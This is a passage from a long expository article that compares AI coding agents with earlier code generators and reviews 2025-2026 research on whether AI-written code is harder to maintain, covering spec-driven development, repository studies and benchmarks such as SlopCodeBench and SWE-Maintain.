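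| Does the same input give the same output? | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the vendor changes the platform | Yes, with the same version of the generator | Often not |
| What becomes the maintained source? | The generated code | The 4GL text | The model in the vendor's format | The model, the handwritten code and often the generator | Usually the generated code |
| Can the tool read code that people have changed by hand? | No, apart from marked sections in some tools | No | No | Rarely, and round-trip tools have to guess | Yes |
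| What happens at the tool's limits? | A programmer edits the output | A programmer writes that part in another language | The user writes custom code or does without | A programmer writes code or extends the generator | The tool usually produces something anyway, which may be wrong |

The last row matters most to people who cannot program. Ruth's wizard had no question about parents' names, so she knew at once that it could not help with them. An LLM will attempt almost any request, and Fowler warns that users may not notice its errors.

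An LLM can give different answers to the same request because it writes a piece at a time, choosing among likely continuations, and most services make that choice partly at random. For this reason, *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of C++ code by people and by AI, had each model solve every task three times. Some variation remains even with the randomness turned off, which *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) attributes partly to numerical effects and to the way a service groups requests into batches. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then be different. The resulting programs may still behave alike, since there are many ways to write the same calculation.

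### The three conditions again

In vibe coding, the maintained source is the generated code, even if only the agent ever edits it. A vibe coder appears to meet the first condition for ignoring generated code, which is that people edit only the generator's input. But old prompts cannot serve as a source, because each refers to the program as it stood at the time. One of Karpathy's examples was to halve the padding on a sidebar, and giving that prompt to the finished program would halve the padding again. Most people do not keep their prompts anyway, which Sean Grove of OpenAI, in a talk called *The New Code* (2025), compared to throwing away source code and carefully preserving the compiled program.

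AI code generation does not meet the second condition, dependable translation by rules the programmer can learn. It does better than a wizard on the third. Errors still appear at a line of code, but the user can paste the message back, as Karpathy did, and the agent will usually explain the fault in English or repair it. This does not help when a program gives a wrong answer without an error message.

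By this test, someone should read all AI-written code in a program that matters. But the test is weaker here because it assumes that only people can read and repair the output, which was true of every earlier tool.

### "AI is another higher-level language"

Parnas thought that "automatic programming" had always meant a higher-level language than the current one, and many people now describe AI in just those terms. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells an AI programming tool called Kiro, opens *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development* with the languages of Backus and Hopper. A survey of research on LLMs and compilers, *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), calls an LLM that turns English into code "the ultimate compiler front-end". The argument runs as follows:

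1. Assembly language, and then languages such as Fortran, let programmers write in terms further from the machine.
2. Once they had a good translator, programmers stopped reading what it produced.
3. An LLM translates English into source code as a compiler translates source code into machine code.
4. Programmers can therefore stop reading source code and maintain the English.

The history is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether people can rely on an LLM as they rely on a compiler.

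The usual objection to AI code generation is that its output is random. Fowler, in an essay quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, pointed out that a Fortran function compiled a hundred times has the same bugs each time, whereas storing a prompt does not guarantee the same result. Haldar replied in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built systems from unreliable components. This is a fair answer, because tests can reject bad results.

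isaacvando.pages.dev's *Nondeterminism's not the problem* makes a better objection. Even an LLM that always gave the same output would need as much review, because a programming language has a definition that programmers can look up and a prompt has none. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from a security firm, gives the example of asking an LLM to "add error handling" to a function. This could mean catching errors as they occur, checking the input beforehand, returning an error code or writing to a log. If the LLM chose the same one every time, Ruth would still have to read or test the code to learn which.

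In the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote a note entitled *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He doubted that instructing machines in English would make life easier, because changing how people and machines communicate can increase the work on both sides. He argued that formal notation rules out all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native language. English feels natural, in his view, because it lets people easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also argued that mathematics had advanced only when it acquired symbols, and that people should regard them as a privilege.

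People who cannot program now make working software with LLMs, so Dijkstra was too pessimistic in suspecting that machines that understood English would be as difficult to use as to make. But his argument about precision does not depend on how good the machine is. An LLM can infer what Ruth probably means better than any earlier program could, but it cannot infer a decision she has not made.

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez applied Dijkstra's note to AI in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). Her example was Symphony, a tool for managing coding agents. OpenAI published a specification of it and invited people to have their own agents build it in any programming language. Gonzalez found that the specification contained lists of database fields, formulas and long passages that were plainly code. When she asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result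 had several bugs, and after she had those fixed, it still made no progress on a request to create an empty project. This was one attempt in a less common language, and newer models might succeed. The specification was also only a sixth as long as OpenAI's own program, so it left a good deal out.

Hillel Wayne's *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* disputes the slogan that a sufficiently detailed spec is code. It argues that a specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and code is one member of that set. A request for a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres leaves open whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609, which for 100 miles gives 160, 161 or 160.9 kilometres. If the person asking would be happy with any of these, the request was detailed enough.

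Wayne is right about first versions, but maintenance is harder. Once people use a program, they come to depend on choices that nobody specified, so the original specification may not be enough to rebuild it. If Ruth had asked only for "a spreadsheet of the members", any column order would have satisfied her in the first week. After the federation had set up its system to read the file, only one order would work. A program regenerated from her original request could match that request and still break the federation's system.

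*Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses a mathematical model to reach a related conclusion. Beyond some level of detail, describing a task in natural language takes more effort than using a formal language. English takes less effort for a rough request, which fits Wayne's example.

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, show what it would take for an LLM to stand in for a compiler. A Djinnlang program is a list of facts about the result. To find the largest number in a list, the programmer states that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. An LLM writes the code. It must also prove that the code meets the specification and that the specification allows only one answer, and a separate program checks the proofs. If *q*(*x*, *o*) means that *o* is an acceptable output for the input *x*, the second requirement is:

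*q*(*x*, *o*₁) and *q*(*x*, *o*₂) together imply *o*₁ = *o*₂

If the programmer had left out the requirement that the result be in the list, then 7, 8 and 9 would all be acceptable answers for the list 3, 5, 7, and the checker would reject the specification.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra each built three programs this way, from specifications of 70 to 166 lines, and met every requirement. Nobody has to read the programs' code to know what it computes, and anyone can regenerate it. But the specifications did not cover speed. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's first version took 0.65 seconds, while GPT's had not finished after 15 minutes. New Jersey had the same problem with Ideal. Djinnlang is also expensive, and Claude spent about six hours and $236 on an 81-line specification.

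Henniger and colleagues also specified Djinnlang's own translator. The specification was 4,088 lines long, partly because they deliberately repeated themselves, and the resulting code was only slightly longer, at 4,715 lines. They consider the difference between a specification language and a programming language "essentially meaningless" under these rules. The comparison with higher-level languages therefore works if the programmer writes in a formal language, but then they are no longer programming in English.

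### "AI can work on code it did not generate"

The case for AI as something new rests on the fourth row of the table:

1. Earlier generators worked only from their own input, and could not take account of code that somebody had written or changed by hand.
2. A coding agent can read and edit ordinary code, whoever wrote it.
3. The owner of a program therefore does not have to choose between using the tool and editing by hand, and can use the tool for every later change.

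The claim about earlier generators is nearly true, since ClassWizard and the round-trip tools were only partial exceptions.

Agents can read ordinary code, though they do not always use what they read correctly. When Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks asked an agent to extend a program, it made useful notes on the existing classes, then mistook the notes for a description of new work and wrote the same classes again. She was describing the models of September 2025 (Böckeler, 2025, *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*). Fowler warns more generally that an LLM asked for one improvement may introduce errors in parts of the program that should not have changed.

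Ruth's case supports the conclusion, because the agent could extend a rule she had written herself. Unlike owners of 4GL and low-code systems, she also does not depend on one vendor. If her AI supplier closes, she still has ordinary source code that another company's agent or a person can take over.

Earlier tools helped maintain only the programs made with them, whereas an AI agent can also work on a COBOL program from 1975 or on code that a wizard generated. But the code does not contain every reason behind it, such as the reason for the federation's order of columns, and Fowler thinks that badly structured code makes changes harder for LLMs too. How often agents get such changes right needs to be measured.

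### Making the specification the source

Some companies want to keep the English specification and treat the code as disposable, which revives the 1983 proposal to maintain specifications instead of programs. In what they call specification-driven development, the user and an agent first write a specification, and the agent then writes the code from it. Böckeler distinguishes three degrees. In "spec-first" work, people use the specification for one task. In "spec-anchored" work, they keep it and update it as the program changes. In "spec-as-source" work, they edit only the specification, never the code.

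Böckeler tried three tools. Kiro takes the user through requirements, design and task documents. GitHub's Spec Kit adds a "constitution" of principles that every change should follow. Böckeler judged both to be mainly spec-first. Tessl, then in a private test, was exploring spec-as-source and, like AppWizard, marked its generated files with a warning not to edit them.

Kiro turned one small bug into four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive documents that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. Tessl generated different code from the same specification on different runs, so Böckeler had to make the specification increasingly specific to get repeatable results. Böckeler, who had worked on model-driven projects, saw a parallel with them. LLMs remove the need for a rigid modelling language and a home-made generator, but a rigid language also let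 tools check that a model was complete and consistent. Böckeler feared that spec-as-source might combine the drawbacks of model-driven development and LLMs, "inflexibility and non-determinism".

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made spec-driven development tools, and examined 266 active public projects. The toolmakers mostly wanted a specification to describe what the software should do but not how. In the projects, an estimated 77.6 per cent of specifications included implementation details, often the names of functions or files. Those details go out of date when somebody reorganises the code, even if the program behaves as before.

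Few of the specifications show signs of upkeep, as 81.5 per cent of the files had no recorded changes after they were created. That figure overstates the neglect, because many of the files were records of a single completed task, and the project history loses track of files that people move. Some interviewees kept their specification current, but others threw theirs away once the code was written. Most interviewees used the method for large new features and skipped it for bug fixes and urgent repairs, the kind of change that also put model-driven diagrams out of date.

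Agarwal and colleagues describe two kinds of mismatch between a specification and its code. Suppose the specification requires the program to log users out after 30 minutes. If the agent writes 60 instead, that is implementation drift. If the team later decides on 60 and changes the code but forgets to update the specification, that is specification decay. Most interviewees had encountered one or the other.

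Most also thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported that working from specifications took about twice as long as prompting directly and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that projects with better specifications had somewhat fewer bugs and less complex code. Both correlations were weak (about −0.2), and careful teams may write both better specifications and better code.

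*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) takes a stronger position, that the specification is the program and people should review it instead of the code. It cites a team of three to seven engineers who built a million lines of code in five months without typing any of it, and who treat their documents as the reference. That is impressive, but a test of the claim would be to delete the code, regenerate it from the documents and see whether users notice a difference.

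Newer tools try to keep the specification and the code consistent. CodeSpeak's *Spec-Driven Code Evolution* describes an early product that turns each change to the specification into a change to the existing code, instead of rewriting the whole program. By the company's figures, a specification is five to ten times shorter than its code. If the specification is right but the code has a bug, the user has the tool fix the code without changing the specification. The owner then has to keep both, because the specification does not include the fix.

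In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) proposes a check that stops programmers from adding a change to the shared code if the code would no longer agree with the specification. This would catch the mismatch over the 60-minute limit in either case. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that such a check can show only that the code and the specification disagree, and somebody has to know whether the team meant to change the limit.

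## Do people find AI-written code harder to maintain?

Most teams that use coding agents still keep the code, whether or not they write a specification, and people still make most of the later changes to it. The most direct way to test whether AI-written code is harder to change is to time developers as they make the same change to programs written with and without AI.

### An experiment with developers

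Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this with 151 volunteers, 95 per cent of them professional developers. About half of the volunteers extended a small Java web application for finding recipes so that users could also search by time. Of the resulting programs, 39 were by people who used AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and 37 were by people who used none. Borg and colleagues then gave each of the other 75 volunteers one of these programs at random and asked them to add a search by cost without using AI.

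Volunteers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI. Times varied so much within each group that the gap could easily have arisen by chance. The finished programs were about equally good. Automated tests covered about 70 per cent of the code in both groups. On CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with each known structural fault, the AI-assisted programs averaged 8.49 and the others 8.44.

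The kinds of fault also differed, which the averages do not show. In 55 per cent of the AI-assisted programs, the new search made an already complicated piece of code worse, usually because the volunteer added another condition to a chain of them. This happened in 31 per cent of the others. However, people who had worked without AI had tended to split their code into smaller pieces, and the volunteers who extended it were more likely to pass long lists of simple values from one piece to the next.

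The experiment does not establish that AI-assisted code is as easy to change. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code, and the upper end would be a slowdown of more than a fifth. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they had 75, which reduced the chance to 57 per cent. The result does make it unlikely that AI assistance doubles the time someone new to the code needs for a small change.

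Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric, so the completion times deserve more weight than the scores. But the times are inexact, because about half of the participants took breaks and most of those supplied their own estimates.

The experiment's date is a more serious limit. The volunteers worked between October 2024 and January 2025, when most people used AI to complete lines or answer questions and few handed it a whole task. The change was also small, with a median of well under 100 added lines. Nobody in either group could ask the previous author anything, so the experiment could not have shown whether people understand their own programs less well when AI helps to write them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) summarises a later experiment by Balepur and colleagues which suggests that they do. Coding agents helped people to complete a first task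 but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

One small change cannot reveal problems that build up over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for such problems in open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers found 806 projects that had added a file of instructions for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor, matched on programming language, age and recent activity.

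Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed over the same months. Suppose that an adopting project goes from 100 warnings to 150, while similar projects go from 100 to 115. The adopter would probably have reached 115 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is the rise from 115 to 150, which is 30 per cent. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the projects alike, such as a general increase in activity. The method assumes that, without Cursor, the adopters would have changed as the other projects did. The two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, which supports this assumption.

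In their first month with Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have and made 55 per cent more commits (recorded changes). After two months these gains had disappeared.

The effects on the code lasted. Warnings from SonarQube, a tool that looks for likely faults without running the program, rose by 30.3 per cent. Code complexity, a score that rises with nested conditions and loops, increased by 41.6 per cent. (The paper's discussion gives 25 per cent, which does not match its results.) Duplicated code rose by 7 per cent, which could be due to chance.

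Most of the extra warnings came from the extra code, so these figures do not mean that Cursor wrote worse code line for line. When He and colleagues allowed for each project's size and how fast it was growing, Cursor no longer had a separate effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9 per cent. Maintainers still have more code to read, as they would if the team had hired more programmers.

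The decline in quality also does not fully explain why the projects slowed down again. In He and colleagues' models, more complex code reduces the number of lines a project adds later, but complexity would have had to roughly triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor. He and colleagues think it more likely that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions, the gain in speed persisted.

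An instruction file shows only that somebody in a project tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools. Both problems would tend to make the effects look smaller than they were. Warnings and complexity rose more where the people who edited the instructions had also made at least 80 per cent of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the rises. But half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company that insists on reviews and tests might have caught more of the problems.

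### Following the code that agents write

Warnings and complexity are indirect signs of trouble. Other researchers have studied how often code written by agents is later changed, and why. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular GitHub projects up to July 2025, and 508 that people had created in the same projects at about the same time. It covered every later commit to these files up to the end of January 2026.

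In their first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the people's files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month, and in total the agents' files received 1,543 commits and the people's files 1,695. Each commit also changed a smaller share of an agent's file than of a person's. Bug fixes made up 11.7 per cent of the commits to agents' files and 16.8 per cent of those to people's files. New features made up 21.8 per cent of the commits to agents' files and 15.1 per cent of those to people's files.

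Sawada and colleagues offer three explanations: the agents' code may be sound, developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand, or some of the files may do nothing that anyone uses. The new features count against the last two, since people rarely extend a file that they are afraid to touch or that nobody needs. The low number of bug fixes is more ambiguous, because it could mean either that the code is sound or that it rarely runs.

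A fourth possibility is that agents and people created different kinds of file. Sawada and colleagues matched the files by project and date but not by purpose, and tests or worked examples need less attention than the core of a program. The people's files received noticeably more documentation changes, which suggests that the two sets were not alike. Sound code is a reasonable explanation for part of the difference, but this comparison cannot show how large a part.

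People made 83 per cent of the commits to files that agents had created and 93 per cent of the commits to files that people had created, so the first figure alone does not show that agents have passed a burden to people. Sawada and colleagues recognised agents by their account names, which means that a change made by an agent but committed by a developer counted as human. People's true share of the work is probably lower for both sets of files.

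A file may mix the work of many authors, so two other groups followed individual lines. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether agents' code was "disposable". The worry came from GitClear, a company that sells code analysis, which had reported that programmers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of lines within two weeks as AI assistants spread. Rahman and colleagues followed every line that 1,470 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject) from agents and 1,332 from people had added to 215 projects.

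Developers did not change agents' lines sooner than people's lines in the same projects. After at least five months, they had changed or deleted 24 per cent of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and 35 per cent of the lines people wrote. Rahman and colleagues class these four as supervised assistants because a developer starts and reviews each task. Developers had changed or deleted 38 per cent of the lines from Devin, an agent that works more independently, but its code did not differ significantly from people's within the same projects.

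*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) covered a later period, from May 2025 to May 2026, in 182 projects. It also found no significant difference in how often agents' and people's lines changed overall, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49 per cent higher rate than people's. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of people's. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code.

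Xia and Miller also ran a security scanner on each commit. For the same amount of code, the agents' commits produced 14 per cent more findings, and the number of serious findings was 51 per cent higher. Scanners raise false alarms, but there is no obvious reason they would raise more for agents' code.

### Duplicated code, reverted changes and review

Duplicated code would make later changes harder, as it did for the Scratch programmers with ten copies of a ghost. He and colleagues found no clear increase in duplication in projects using Cursor. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gives more reason for concern. In its benchmark, agents worked through a series of requests in real projects and often wrote a new function when the project already had one that did the job. The duplicate can pass every test, so only a reader who knows the rest of the program will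 notice it.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers have to point to code outside the proposed change more often as a project grows, whether an agent or a person wrote the change. The paper's hypothesis was that the increase would be steeper for agents, because an agent sees less of a large project than someone who works in it every day. The evidence for a steeper increase was weak and depended on how the analysis was set up.

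Maintainers accept most pull requests from at least some AI agents. In research by Watanabe and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, maintainers accepted 83.8 per cent of 567 pull requests from Claude Code. Reviewing agents' code can still take work. Sawada and colleagues cite an analysis in which people deleted about a tenth of the methods (named blocks of code) in agents' pull requests during review.

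Reverts, in which a team undoes a change completely, are too rare to support firm conclusions. In Xia and Miller's data, they affected lines written by agents 42 per cent more often than lines written by people, but the confidence interval runs from 43 per cent less often to three and a half times as often.

Xia and Miller think the difficulty lies in review. Before AI, a team could produce code only about as fast as its members could understand it. An agent can now write far more, but reviewers read no faster. Their data offer some support for this. For every additional ten percentage points of pull requests that a project accepted without review, its agent-written lines changed at a rate about 6 per cent higher relative to its human-written lines. But projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined together explained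 only 6 per cent of the variation between projects.

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict on several points. Sawada and colleagues found fewer bug fixes in agents' code, while Xia and Miller found more. Popescu and colleagues reported that people's lines last longer than those of every agent they examined, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that several agents' code lasts as long as people's or longer. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalyzed lines they had already tracked to test how much such findings depend on the method. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying nine choices such as what counts as one unit of code and how long to follow it.

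For the supervised assistants, mostly Copilot, the choices made little difference to the direction of the result. In 24 of 44 versions, their code lasted significantly longer than people's. In 19 there was no significant difference, and in one their code changed sooner. For Devin, the choices could produce almost any result. The table gives the rate at which Devin's lines changed, divided by the rate for people's lines, so a figure above 1 means Devin's code changed sooner.

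| How Rahman and colleagues made the comparison | Devin's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 0.90 |
| Every pull request counts equally | 1.19 |
| Every block of added lines counts equally | 1.56 |
| Every line counts equally, without the largest Devin pull request | 1.42 |
| Every line counts equally, with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 |
| Every line counts equally, only in the 31 projects with code from both | 0.62 |

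Much of this is due to one pull request, which held 42 per cent of all Devin's lines and which developers had hardly changed. It makes Devin's code look durable if every line counts equally, but it is only one of 412 if every pull request does. Both methods are legitimate, but the first describes the typical line and the second the typical contribution.

Statistical significance also depended on the method. One commit can change hundreds of lines in a project, so those lines are not separate pieces of evidence. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing significantly sooner than people's. When they allowed for lines from the same project changing together, only three did, about as many as they got after shuffling the labels "Devin" and "human" at random. Devin's code could still be less durable than people's,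 because within the 31 shared projects the method could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

Studies disagree about bug fixes largely because they classify commits differently. Many rely on keywords in the commit message, which can be misleading. Rahman and colleagues found one commit whose message began with "fix" but which only tidied the layout of some code. They had people label 618 commits by hand, and language models agreed with these labels far better than keyword rules did. After they corrected the models' labels for known errors, about one change in four fixed a bug, whether AI or a person had written the code.

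Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's measure to their own data. Agents' lines underwent corrective changes at a rate 32 per cent lower than people's when changes were labelled by keyword, and 37 per cent higher when language models did the labelling. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results weaken Xia and Miller's finding but don't refute it, because Xia and Miller followed more recent code and used more careful rules, which closely matched a person's judgement on a sample of 100 commits. A moderately higher rate of bug fixes in agents' code is plausible, but no other group has confirmed it yet.

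Different definitions also explain why studies disagree about who repairs agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who counted only verified fixes within 30 days, reported that agents make about 70 per cent of the follow-up fixes to their own pull requests. Sawada and colleagues, who counted every kind of change over at least six months, had found people doing most of the maintenance. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 88 per cent of all later commits to agents' code, but when an agent made one, it was nearly always the agent that had written the code.

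The tools also changed between studies. Borg and colleagues' volunteers mostly used assistants from 2024, He and colleagues' projects had adopted Cursor by early 2025, and the agents in Sawada's and Rahman's data wrote their code before August 2025. Of these studies, only Xia and Miller's includes code that agents wrote in 2026. Labels such as "human" have also become less reliable, since a developer can paste in an AI's answer without leaving a trace. Such mislabeling would make code by people and agents look more alike than it is.

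Another problem with all the studies of public projects is that developers choose which jobs to give to agents. If they hand over the easy ones, agents' code will need less attention however well or badly agents write. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this. It is a registered report, which sets out the hypotheses and methods before the work begins, and it has no results yet. The researchers will take bug reports and requests that people resolved before 2021 in long-established open-source projects, restore each program to its state just before the change, and have agents built on three different language models do the same job. Analysis tools will then compare the agents' changes with the original ones for complexity, duplication and other signs of technical debt.

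Agents and people will therefore have been given the same tasks, and no AI can have helped with the human versions. But the projects are public, so the original solutions may be in the models' training data, which would make agents look better than they are on new work. The comparison will also rely on measurements of the code. Nobody will be asked to change the agents' versions afterwards, as Borg's volunteers were, so the results will not show how many minutes the extra complexity adds to a person's work.

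## Can AI agents maintain the code that AI agents write?

How hard people find AI-written code would matter much less if they never had to change it. No earlier generator could take over that work, but a coding agent can at least attempt it, which is the strongest reason to think that AI breaks with the past. Until recently, most tests of coding agents asked for one change to a program that people had written. Several groups have now made agents change the same program repeatedly, so that each change builds on the agent's earlier work.

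### Programs that grow in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent has to extend its program to meet a new specification. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for pieces of text. At later checkpoints, the tool has to handle other languages, search by the structure of the code, and make corrections automatically. An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to undo them at the second checkpoint.

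The specifications describe what the program must do and leave its internal organisation to the agent. The agent cannot see the tests or the later specifications. It also starts each checkpoint with no memory of the previous ones, so it can learn about its earlier work only from the code.

Orlanski and colleagues measured code quality in two ways. One is erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions (named blocks of code) with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function. To calculate the share, they measure each function's "mass", which is its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines.

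Take an invented membership program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a member | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Print the list | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Export to a spreadsheet | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Only the first function is above the limit, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.80. The club then wants new checks that need five decisions and 21 lines. If the agent adds them to the first function, its mass becomes 25 × 11 = 275 and erosion rises to 275/325, or 0.85. If the agent puts them in a new function of 25 lines with a complexity of 6, erosion falls to 200/280, or 0.71.

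Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. Suppose that in the same 150 lines, a set of rules flags 30 as wasteful, 24 are copies of other lines, and nine lines are in both groups. Verbosity is then (30 + 24 − 9)/150, or 0.30.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved all the checkpoints of any problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, solved 14.8 per cent of the checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one run, the main function that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the model wrote separate, nearly identical code for each of seven options.

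They also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, which averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars scored about the same as famous ones, so the gap is not only due to picking well-run projects. But people did not write solutions to the same 36 problems, and the agents' programs are much smaller than most of the projects. In a short program, one long function can hold most of the mass. Orlanski and colleagues also calculated that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as per sampled commit in the projects, but this is weak evidence because a checkpoint and a commit are not the same amount of work.

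### Telling agents to write better code

Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, and their programs started with 34 to 58 per cent less erosion and 28 to 36 per cent less verbosity than without it. In most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same pace. With the prompt, the agents solved 2.4 percentage points fewer checkpoints on average, a difference of about five of the 196 that may be due to chance.

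Asking an agent to clean up code afterwards is less promising. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), agents were repeatedly asked to refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does, but they mostly made ordinary edits. Recognisable restructuring, such as moving or extracting a function, made up 7 to 21 per cent of outcomes, depending on the model, and the agents added more code than they removed.

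Giving agents exact measurements of their code works much better than only reminding them to keep it simple. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), a program checked the code after every turn in which the agent changed it, and gave the agent a list of any changed functions with a complexity above 6. A control group got the same reminder to keep code simple, but no list. On SlopCodeBench, the control group's final erosion ranged from 0.05 to 0.70 depending on the model, while the agents that got the list ended with almost none. The list did not clearly change the share of hidden tests that the programs passed, although a small loss is possible.

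Some of this improvement is cosmetic. An agent could remove all the erosion from the membership program by splitting its longest function into four, even if a reader then had to follow the same decisions through four places. Chapados and colleagues tested for this by moving helper functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8 to 18 per cent of the improvement remained. The same three models did simplify something, because their code had 14 to 21 per cent fewer branches in total. It seems that agents can keep to a measurable standard of tidiness if something checks them constantly, and that the standard must be chosen carefully.

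### How strict the scoring is

By November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard of a company that supports the benchmark, included much newer models. These are some of the runs, most of them at a very high effort setting:

| Model | Strict score (%) | Isolated score (%) | Core score (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
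| GPT 5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.4 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 13.3 | 28.1 | 68.4 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, 16.3 per cent, but passed only three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5. Its code was less verbose than the average for the 473 human projects, and most of the newer models wrote less verbose code than those of early 2026. Erosion shows no such trend, and GPT-6 Astra's erosion score was 0.70 at a medium effort setting. The leaderboard did not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

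The scores differ so much because they count different things. The strict score requires the program to pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones. If an agent overlooks one case at the second of five checkpoints, it fails that checkpoint. Nobody tells it about the fault, so unless it happens to fix it, it also fails the remaining three, however good the rest of its work is. The isolated score ignores the earlier tests, and the core score counts only behaviour that the specification states or shows.

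Even the isolated score is strict, because a program that fails one of many hidden tests fails the checkpoint. A program with a 99 per cent chance of passing each of 100 independent tests has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of passing them all. Chapados and colleagues found that the share of tests passed on SlopCodeBench was already close to its maximum, even with small models. So the typical program mostly works but fails in a few unusual cases.

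The strict score is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can make a whole series of changes alone without leaving any faults, which agents rarely manage, but it doesn't show how useful they are to someone who tries the program after each change and reports what is wrong. The score would also be easier to interpret if professional programmers had attempted the same problems, because some hidden tests check cases that the specification only implies, and people overlook those too.

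### The same change from two starting points

When an agent fails at a later change, the change may have been hard in itself, or the agent's earlier code may have made it harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these possibilities with a benchmark, SWE-Maintain. They took 100 series of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. The request, the agent and the hidden tests were the same both times.

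Pan and colleagues used five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two small, cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The makers of these models also had stronger ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With most of the systems, the small models completed only about half of the first changes.

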